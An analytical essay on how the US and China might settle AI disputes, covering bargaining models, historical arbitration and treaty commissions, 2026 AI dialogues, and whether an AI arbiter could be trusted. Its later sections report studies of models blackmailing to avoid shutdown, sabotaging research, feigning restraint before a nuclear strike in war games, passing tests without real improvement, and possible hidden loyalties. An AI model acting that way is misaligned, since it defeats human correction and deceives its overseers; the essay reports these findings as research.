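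A shorter deal, or one the parties can renegotiate, lowers the stakes. Fearon notes that some international agreements build in regular renegotiation. This would work well for a cap on computing power, which soon becomes outdated anyway, but renegotiation works badly when one side expects to fall behind. In the example of shifting power, B would reject a deal that the two states could reopen later, because by then A would be strong enough to demand nearly everything. B needs a lasting promise, which is the hardest kind to negotiate.

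As a compromise, the two states could make only a minimum share permanent. Suppose each were guaranteed 0.3 of the yearly benefits, and they bargained over the remaining 0.4 every five years. The winner of each round would gain at most 2 (0.4 a year for five years), however long the arrangement lasted. Neither state could lose everything, but the guarantee would still need an enforcer if one state became much stronger.

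### Where AI does not fit the models

In the arming model, each state chooses its strength once, before the talks, and knows what it has chosen. But AI software can improve during the talks. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a report to a mediator that was accurate when made would be off by a factor of about 1.7 six months later. A government may also not know how capable its own AI is, so its report could be wrong even if it is honest.

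Secret progress in software may also be cheap compared with what is at stake. In the model, low arming costs make direct talks harmful and a mediator more valuable. This is an argument for a confidential channel on AI capabilities, if both governments would report truthfully through it. Inspections might help more, since governments could hide less. But Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspection or spying would increase or reduce arming.

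A decisive advantage would also change the numbers. If a strong state always beat a weak one, and war destroyed only a tenth of the stake, g would rise from 0.87 to 8. A strong state would then accept an even split only if it were at least 89 percent sure that its rival was strong too. If the cost of arming stayed at 0.08, each state would arm 89 percent of the time even with the best mediator, and the total risk of war would be about 16 percent.

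Fast shifts in power are the most serious problem. Suppose a weak state accepts a settlement worth 0.37, and a breakthrough then makes it the stronger state. It can now expect 0.63 from war, and nothing in the mediator's settlement stops it from attacking. Fearon's model allows for cheating, but only against a victim that can still retaliate.

The models therefore support using a confidential go-between for disputes about what each side's AI can do, and making agreements that expire soon enough that neither side spends years fighting over the terms. They do not support relying on a mediator, or on a court that cannot enforce its rulings, once an agreement depends on the restraint of a state that may soon be able to overpower its rival. Such an agreement needs an enforcer or limits that slow the shift in power, and the two states must still agree on the terms.

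## What great powers have accepted in practice

Great powers have obeyed international rulings against them more often than skeptics suggest, but mostly in disputes where losing would do them little harm. On security, they have preferred commissions where the two sides talk without anyone issuing a ruling.

### How common binding settlement is

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos randomly sampled 234 treaties registered with the United Nations for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). About half had a provision on settling disputes, ranging from an instruction to negotiate to compulsory adjudication. States tended to include one when each could gain by cheating, when one might later regret its promise, or when the future was hard to foresee. States that left one out may therefore not have expected to need it.

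An agreement to limit AI would have all three problems, so if it followed this pattern, it would have a dispute provision. But security treaties tend to have weak dispute provisions or none. None of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow let arbitrators rule against a government, though nearly all modern investment treaties do.

States can also accept the authority of the International Court of Justice in advance, for legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. More than 70 have, usually with exceptions. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain still does:

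| Country | Position on the court's compulsory jurisdiction |
|---|---|
| Britain | Accepts it, but since 2017 has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four countries in this table also accept the court's authority |
| France | Withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests in the Pacific |
| United States | Announced its withdrawal in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua |
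| China | In 1972 the communist government disowned the previous government's acceptance |
| Russia | Has never accepted it, and neither did the Soviet Union |

Three of these governments reacted to actual or threatened lawsuits about the use of force or nuclear weapons. Britain added its exception after the Marshall Islands tried to sue it for failing to disarm.

Territorial disputes are a harder test than most, because states often fight over land. *The Democratic Peace and Territorial Conflict in the Twentieth Century* (2002), by Paul Huth and Todd Allee, catalogues 348 of them between 1919 and 1995. Their later article, *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), compares nearly 1,500 attempts to settle such disputes. Governments nearly always negotiated rather than going to a court or an arbitrator. They were more likely to use one when a concession would have caused trouble at home, because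 leaders who give up territory look less weak if they can blame the judges.

When states do use a court, they usually obey it. In *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel studied claims to land, rivers and sea areas and found that states were most likely to carry out a settlement when an international body had made a binding decision.

This evidence is skewed because states choose which disputes to submit. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes the loser would obey a ruling, and in the other 20, which involve vital interests, it would refuse. Governments have a fair idea which disputes are vital, so they send 20 of the ordinary ones to court and only one of the vital ones. Losers then obey 20 of 21 rulings, or 95 percent. If every dispute had to go to court, they would obey only 80 percent, and all 20 refusals would involve interests worth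 fighting for.

Researchers can adjust for the value of the land or the balance of power, but not for what leaders privately expect. A high rate of compliance is therefore good evidence that courts help states that want to settle, but much weaker evidence about an arbiter, human or artificial, that would decide every dispute between two rivals whether or not they wanted it to.

International law can help states settle disputes even if they never go to court. *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2011) found that states were more likely to settle territorial disputes peacefully when the law clearly favored one of them, because both could predict the likely settlement. Rivals negotiating over AI have no comparable body of law.

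### Rulings that the losers obeyed

Britain's payment for the *Alabama* is the best-known case of a great power obeying a costly ruling. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy that destroyed many Union merchant ships. Senator Charles Sumner argued that Britain had prolonged the war and owed more than $2 billion.

The two governments agreed on much before the arbitration began. In a treaty of 1871, Britain expressed regret that the ships had escaped and accepted three rules on what a neutral country must do to keep warships from leaving its ports. The arbitrators then applied these rules to the case. The arbitration nearly collapsed when the United States still asked for the cost of the longer war, and it went ahead only after the arbitrators indicated that they would not consider that claim.

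In September 1872 four of the five arbitrators, all but the British one, awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. Britain paid within a year. The sum was less than a twentieth of the British government's annual spending. Britain also gained something from the rules, because it had the world's largest merchant fleet and American shipyards might otherwise have built raiders for its enemies in a future war.

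The United States has also accepted rulings about things it valued. In October 1984, a five-judge panel of the International Court of Justice drew a sea boundary between the United States and Canada across Georges Bank, one of the richest fishing grounds in the Atlantic. Neither country got the line it wanted, but both accepted the ruling. They had brought the case jointly and had a say in which judges would hear it.

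The stakes were limited, and both sides had consented to each case. The loser gave up nothing that would have weakened it in the next dispute, so the commitment problem hardly arose.

### Rulings that the losers rejected

In November 1984, six weeks after the Georges Bank ruling, the same court decided it could hear Nicaragua's complaint against the United States. The CIA had mined Nicaraguan harbors, and the United States was arming rebels known as the contras. The Reagan administration argued that no court was equipped to judge a continuing armed conflict, and in January 1985 it withdrew from the case.

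The court ruled in June 1986 that the United States had broken international law, must stop, and owed compensation. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which had better relations with Washington, dropped the claim.

China did much the same thirty years later. In 2013 the Philippines took it to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. They did not decide who owned the islands. China called the award null and void and kept its ships and artificial islands in place.

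The United States and China each argued that the judges had no right to hear the case against it. The United States had accepted the court's authority in 1946 with several exceptions, and in 2006 China had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries and military activities. Each believed that its exceptions covered the dispute, but the judges disagreed. A state that accepts an arbiter in advance is therefore also trusting the arbiter to interpret the limits on its own powers. A joint body on AI would have the same difficulty. If it could rule only on "dangerous" training runs, for example, someone would have to decide whether a disputed run counted as dangerous.

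In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted a ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. That seems broadly right, but the claim partly depends on letting each state say afterwards what its security required. Great powers sometimes pay after refusing to appear in court. Russia boycotted a case about its seizure of a Greenpeace ship in 2013, and six years later paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to end the dispute.

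### The Beagle Channel

A dispute between Argentina and Chile shows that a mediator can help after a ruling has failed. Neither country was a great power, but they came very close to war. Both claimed three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five judges from the International Court of Justice, under the formal authority of the British crown. The 1977 award gave the islands to Chile.

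Argentina's military government cared less about the islands than about the waters around them, which would have extended Chile's reach into the Atlantic. It declared the award void in January 1978. That December, its forces were preparing to invade when Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè. Both governments accepted papal mediation the next month and promised not to use force.

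The mediation took almost six years. The Pope's first proposal, in 1980, would have given Chile the islands and let the two countries share rights in part of the sea. Chile accepted it but Argentina did not. Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, and an elected government replaced the military one the following year. About four-fifths of Argentine voters approved a settlement in a referendum in November 1984, and the two countries signed it a few days later. Chile kept the islands, and Argentina got most of the waters it cared about.

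The judges had to decide who owned the islands under existing treaties, so they could not give one side land and the other side sea. The mediator could, which made the dispute divisible. He could also wait for a government that was able to accept a settlement. But while the military ruled Argentina, the mediation produced no agreement and mainly kept the two armies apart. In a dispute about a fast-moving technology, a six-year wait might let one side win outright.

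### A trade court without judges

The United States and China have had an agreed way to settle one large class of disputes, those over trade commitments. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a panel judges whether a country has broken its commitments, and the loser can appeal to a body of seven judges. The ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may impose tariffs up to an approved amount.

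For two decades, the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes worked fairly well, even against the largest economies. President George W. Bush dropped his steel tariffs in 2003 after losing a case, with the European Union ready to retaliate. China ended its export quotas on rare earths, which are essential for electronics and weapons, after losing a case to the United States, the European Union and Japan in 2014. The organization has no force of its own, so the pressure to comply came from other members, who could raise tariffs and would meet the loser again in many later cases.

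The United States then disabled the system without leaving it. Appointing an appeals judge requires every member's consent. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and three are required to hear an appeal. The Biden administration also blocked appointments.

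American officials of both parties complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, treated their own past decisions as binding precedent and missed their deadlines. Some trade lawyers shared parts of this criticism. But because the appeals body now has no judges, a losing country can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The United States did this in January 2023, after a panel rejected its claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminum. China, the European Union and others have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals, but the United States has not joined.

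The dispute closest to AI never reached a ruling. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about American limits on exports of advanced chips. The United States answered that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

The WTO's decline is a warning for any joint body on AI. A great power that comes to dislike an arbiter can obstruct it without open defiance by holding up appointments, money or information. A joint AI body would therefore need rules that let it keep working when one member stopped cooperating, and both governments would have to accept those rules while each still thought it might be that member.

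### China's mediation organization

China has put forward a different kind of institution, the International Organization for Mediation. China and 32 other countries signed the convention creating it in Hong Kong in May 2025, and it opened that October. It offers to mediate between states, between a state and a foreign investor, and between companies, but only if the parties agree to take part.

Mediation suits China, which rejected the South China Sea award, because a mediator cannot rule against it. The mediator in Meirowitz and colleagues' model also needed no enforcement power, but it did have to keep each side's secrets from the other. The United States did not sign the convention, and it is very unlikely to tell an organization based in China how capable its unreleased AI models are. The organization may be useful to other countries, but the United States and China would need a mediator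 from elsewhere.

### Commissions that could not rule

The nuclear treaties left disputes to consultative commissions, which had no power to rule on them. The American-Soviet commission created in 1972 met at least twice a year, in private, and in its first years the two sides settled several complaints there. In one case, American crews had been putting shelters over missile silos during construction, which hid the silos from Soviet satellites. After the Soviet side objected, the Americans made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. In another, the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling some old launchers and promised to catch up.

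In such cases neither side had much to lose by giving way. A harder case arose in 1983, when an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders and facing outward, so that they could not easily guide a defense of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of miles inland and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials told the commission that the radar was for tracking satellites, a purpose the treaty permitted.

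The commission could get no further. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984, and the Soviet Union made its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations, let a group of American congressmen visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. The United States still refused to sign a new treaty on long-range missiles until the radar was gone. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to tear it down, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation.

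Resolving the radar dispute took six years, a new Soviet leader and something Moscow wanted in return. The treaty survived the delay because a half-built radar gave the Soviet Union no military advantage, and the United States could watch it from space while the two governments argued. But a breach of an AI agreement might be complete before a commission had met twice.

By contrast, a dispute over a Russian missile ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States identified it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 kilometers, just below the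 banned range.

The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017, for the first time in more than a decade, but made no progress. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a missile container to journalists and foreign officers, but the United States stayed away, arguing that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it. Russia complained that American launchers in Romania, built for defensive missiles, could also fire banned ones. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Less than three weeks later it fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same type as those in Romania.

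An impartial panel with the right to inspect both systems might have settled the facts, but it might not have saved the treaty. A party that no longer wants a treaty can use a disputed breach as a reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and by 2019 many American officials wanted to be free to match the missiles China had built. Russia had similar complaints about its neighbors.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stayed in operation for years despite a dispute that its commission never resolved. To meet the limits, the United States had altered some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes were permanent. Both countries stayed within the limits anyway, and their inspectors carried out more than 300 visits.

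Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission was due to discuss restarting them in November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He blamed American support for Ukraine, including help with attacks on Russian bomber bases. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement.

The halt to New START inspections is some of the best evidence for settling disputes first. A war over something else caused it, and better rules for the commission would not have prevented it. But by then New START had limited both arsenals for twelve years, even though Russia annexed Crimea in that time and relations were already bad. Limited agreements can survive a serious quarrel between the parties, though perhaps not a large war in which one of them arms the other's enemy.

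### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have started to build arrangements of this kind for AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to concede much, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the agreement included no way to verify that the other side was complying. Verification would be difficult because satellite images can show how many missiles a country has, but not whether a person or a program has the authority to launch them.

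According to Al Majalla's *Can technology save a world hurtling toward disorder?*, China halted nuclear arms control talks in mid-2024 because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. Officials complained that Beijing would not conclude substantive agreements on nuclear weapons or climate unless Taiwan was also up for negotiation. A few months later, the two presidents still agreed on a shared principle in their statement, although the dispute over Taiwan was no closer to settlement. But the more detailed talks that the Biden administration wanted produced no substantive agreement.

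### The dialogue and the incident channel

The next step came in September 2026. At a round of trade consultations that month, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Afterwards each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both on AI:

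| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

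"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so the difference in names probably matters less than it seems. But if an incident involved an ordinary program, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covered it.

The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two leaders did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

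The channel is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's fear, expressed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

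An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold for reporting matters. While OpenAI was training and testing a model, the model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government database instead, Washington might have considered the matter too small to report, while Beijing, finding the intrusion on its own, might have suspected American spies.

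Great powers have accepted an international inquiry into a dangerous accident before. In October 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing at least two fishermen. Many people in Britain demanded war. The two governments instead asked five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, to find out what had happened. The admirals reported in February 1905 that no torpedo boats had been there. They had no power to order anything, but both governments accepted their account of the facts, and Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation. An AI incident channel could include a similar inquiry, but engineers would have to examine a model and its records, and governments and companies would be far less willing to show those than a ship's log.

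### The November understanding on military decisions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out larger plans before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that in September he had also mentioned protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

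It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's published remarks afterwards mention a session of the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have been the only exchange.

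On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The difference matters because warships already carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order. A rule about any military decision would forbid that, while a rule about major actions would probably allow it.

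The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent may still be right, since such accounts often leave things out and the two statements are compatible. But if the Chinese army gave an AI more authority next year, the United States could not point to a Chinese text that forbade it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

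The two governments also disagree about what should come next. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his government further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead.

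The trade talks are separate, but they also avoid the hardest questions. The two countries have set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes that the board's work excludes AI, advanced chips, export controls and Taiwan. CFR calls the new boards "a management device", not a strategic settlement. The AI talks began as part of the trade consultations, so a new tariff fight could interrupt them, as the war in Ukraine interrupted the nuclear inspections.

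Of the four levels of coordination, Washington and Beijing have only begun the first, contact and incident channels. They have agreed to create a channel but have not publicly explained how it will operate. Their promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions resemble the second level, verified limits, but include no means of verification. Neither government has offered to let a joint body make decisions for it, which would be the third. Both presidents have also insisted on human control of armed force, which points away from the fourth level, where an AI would have the final say.

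## Could both sides trust an AI to decide?

Neither Washington nor Beijing is about to accept an AI as its judge. Whether they could sensibly do so later depends on what they could first find out about the AI. A government that goes to court can study a human judge's past rulings, career and nationality. Before it accepted an AI's ruling as final, it would need to know five things:

1. The AI follows the agreed rules, and gives the same ruling however a lawyer words the case.
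2. It has no hidden loyalty to the people or the country that built it.
3. It treats both sides alike, so that the ruling would stay the same if the two countries changed places.
4. It resists manipulation by either side.
5. People can correct it or switch it off.

A failure on any of these five tests could ruin the arrangement. If a government were 95 percent sure of each, and the failures were independent, it would be only 77 percent sure of all five. In the earlier example of shifting power, B had to be about 92 percent sure of an AI enforcer to prefer it to war, so it would have to be more than 98 percent sure of each test. These numbers are rough, because one mistake in training could cause several failures at once.

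### National bias

American and Chinese models disagree most about the disputes that an arbiter would find hardest. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned five American models, five Chinese models and one European model about seven subjects. A model that agrees with everything can look biased, so they tested each claim along with its opposite. For example, one claim was that an American promise to defend Taiwan did more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the reverse. A model that agreed with both scored zero for bias.

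They asked each form 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, and scored the answers from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American). These are the averages for six of the subjects:

| Subject | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Technology and chips | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
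| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Dominance of the dollar | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |

All eleven models, including the American ones, gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average. Portuguese shifted the answers by only 0.12, so the cause is probably what people write in Mandarin, not just the use of a language other than English.

Language also affects models' answers about the war between Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is an English- or Mandarin-speaking country. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. The answers favored Ukraine in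 every language, but less strongly in the languages of countries that give Ukraine less support. Part of the variation may come from poor comprehension, since the least pro-Ukrainian answers were in Sango, a central African language that probably has little text for models to learn from.

A treaty between the United States and China would normally have English and Chinese texts of equal force. An AI could work through each case in both languages and rule only when the results matched. That would remove some of the bias, but the AI would probably be unable to rule on the cases about Taiwan, for which the two governments would most need an arbiter.

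National bias does not seem inevitable. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared a Korean, a Chinese and a Japanese model on four East Asian disputes, including the one over the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu. The Korean model consistently took Korea's side and the Chinese model generally took China's, but the Japanese model showed no clear bias. Two governments might therefore be able to train much of the bias out of a joint model, if they could agree on what an unbiased answer was. A bias score of zero would not settle that, because an arbiter that followed the law could still appear to favor one side. For example, an arbiter that applied the 2016 award on the South China Sea would reject China's historic claims and look pro-American.

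### The same question asked again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them advise real countries in 151 invented situations involving nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of each situation five times, with the options in random order.

When a model was asked about the same crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some answers and something milder in others. Developers could reduce this inconsistency by making the model less random or by taking the majority of many answers. But consistency doesn't guarantee safe advice. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

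The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. An arbiter might also have good reason to treat two countries differently, but the losing country would want proof that the reason came from the treaty and not from the AI's training data.

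Added wording also changed some models' answers. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

Governments would try much harder than this to sway the arbiter. If each government had a copy of the arbiter, it could have its own AI test millions of versions of its argument on that copy and submit the one that worked best. Locking the copies away would make this harder, but it would also make the arbiter harder to inspect.

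A government might also influence an AI arbiter years before it is built, by filling the internet with its own account of a dispute. Chupilkin cites research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material can change a model's answers.

### Models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

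Each model escalated to the level of tactical nuclear strikes or beyond in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a smaller move, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it to all-out war.

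These results are weak evidence of how an AI would judge a dispute, because the models were playing one side and trying to win. The situation clearly affects what models recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models that advised a country but had no opponent to beat recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. Both studies also used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

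Payne's games are more useful as a warning to governments that might want to try out an AI on small cases before giving it large ones, because its record on the small cases may not predict what it does later. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. In one game with a deadline, it built up a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

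### Finding common ground

AI has done better when its job is to help people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator known as the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and studied it with 5,734 people in Britain. It worked in four steps:

1. The members of a group each wrote down an opinion on a social or political question.
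2. One language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft.
4. The members criticized the result, and the system revised it.

About 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and they rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

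The developers' follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), explains that common ground can be modest. People may accept a statement for the sake of discussion without believing it, or the mediator may only list what they agree and disagree about. That would suit rival governments. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a suspected breach, a list of the facts both accepted would help even if neither changed its mind. The essay also notes that researchers have done little to measure how well such systems work.

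Later projects have tried to save people's time. People who use the Habermas Machine still have to read and write at every stage, so *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative to do this for them. Governments already have diplomats for this work, so they would gain less.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximize agreement may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data and of a method for combining opinions already contains a view of what discussion is for. Rival powers would have to make these choices too, which raises the regress argument again on a smaller scale. But the choices matter much less if either side can reject the result.

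A bigger difference is that rival states have much to gain by lying, while the British participants had little. This is why a mediator between rival states must be ready to quit. Two nuclear powers would hardly believe a person who threatened to quit, but engineers could program an AI to do so under fixed conditions, if both governments would accept a mediator that might abandon them in a crisis.

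### AI arbitrators in commercial cases

Companies can already have an AI draft the decision in a real dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private arbitration, made an AI arbitrator available in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and that both parties must agree to use it.

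The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator reads the documents, identifies the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and can change the result before it becomes binding. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls the system a supervised workflow and "not a robot judge". Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* found in February 2026 that the association still used it only for construction cases.

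A similar system could help with technical questions under an AI treaty, such as whether a company's electricity records match the number of chips it has declared. It would have far less to learn from, because nothing comparable to the 1,500 past rulings exists for such questions. Choosing a human reviewer would also be harder. Two builders can accept one whom the association appoints, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a reviewer, who would be the real arbitrator.

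### Does training produce the intended character?

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. An arbiter that did this would fail the fifth test, that people can correct it or switch it off. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train the behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took the bait in three kinds of test, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

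| Extra training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises people who face dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging, because the training did not resemble the tests. In a separate experiment, training on both documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

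But Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can pass a test without improving much elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Two governments could be misled in the same way if they approved an AI arbiter because it did well on practice cases.

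Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since Lindsey describes what often happens in practice, while Kutasov and colleagues show that well-chosen training can carry over to situations unlike those in the training. They also say that their tests cover only some kinds of failure and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. A method that usually works may be good enough for a writing assistant, but an arbiter between nuclear powers would have to behave well even in a dispute nobody had foreseen.

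AI may speed up the repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress because all ten problems already had public tests. A hidden loyalty would be much harder to measure, because the government that planted it would also train the model to pass the test.

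### What joint training and inspection could establish

Suppose the two governments train an arbiter together in a neutral country, and engineers from both sides approve every file. They could learn a good deal about it, but not everything they would want to know:

| Question | What they could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model they trained? | A digital fingerprint of its weights would reveal any change | Very little |
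| What did it learn from? | Both could keep all the training data | Which texts led to a particular ruling |
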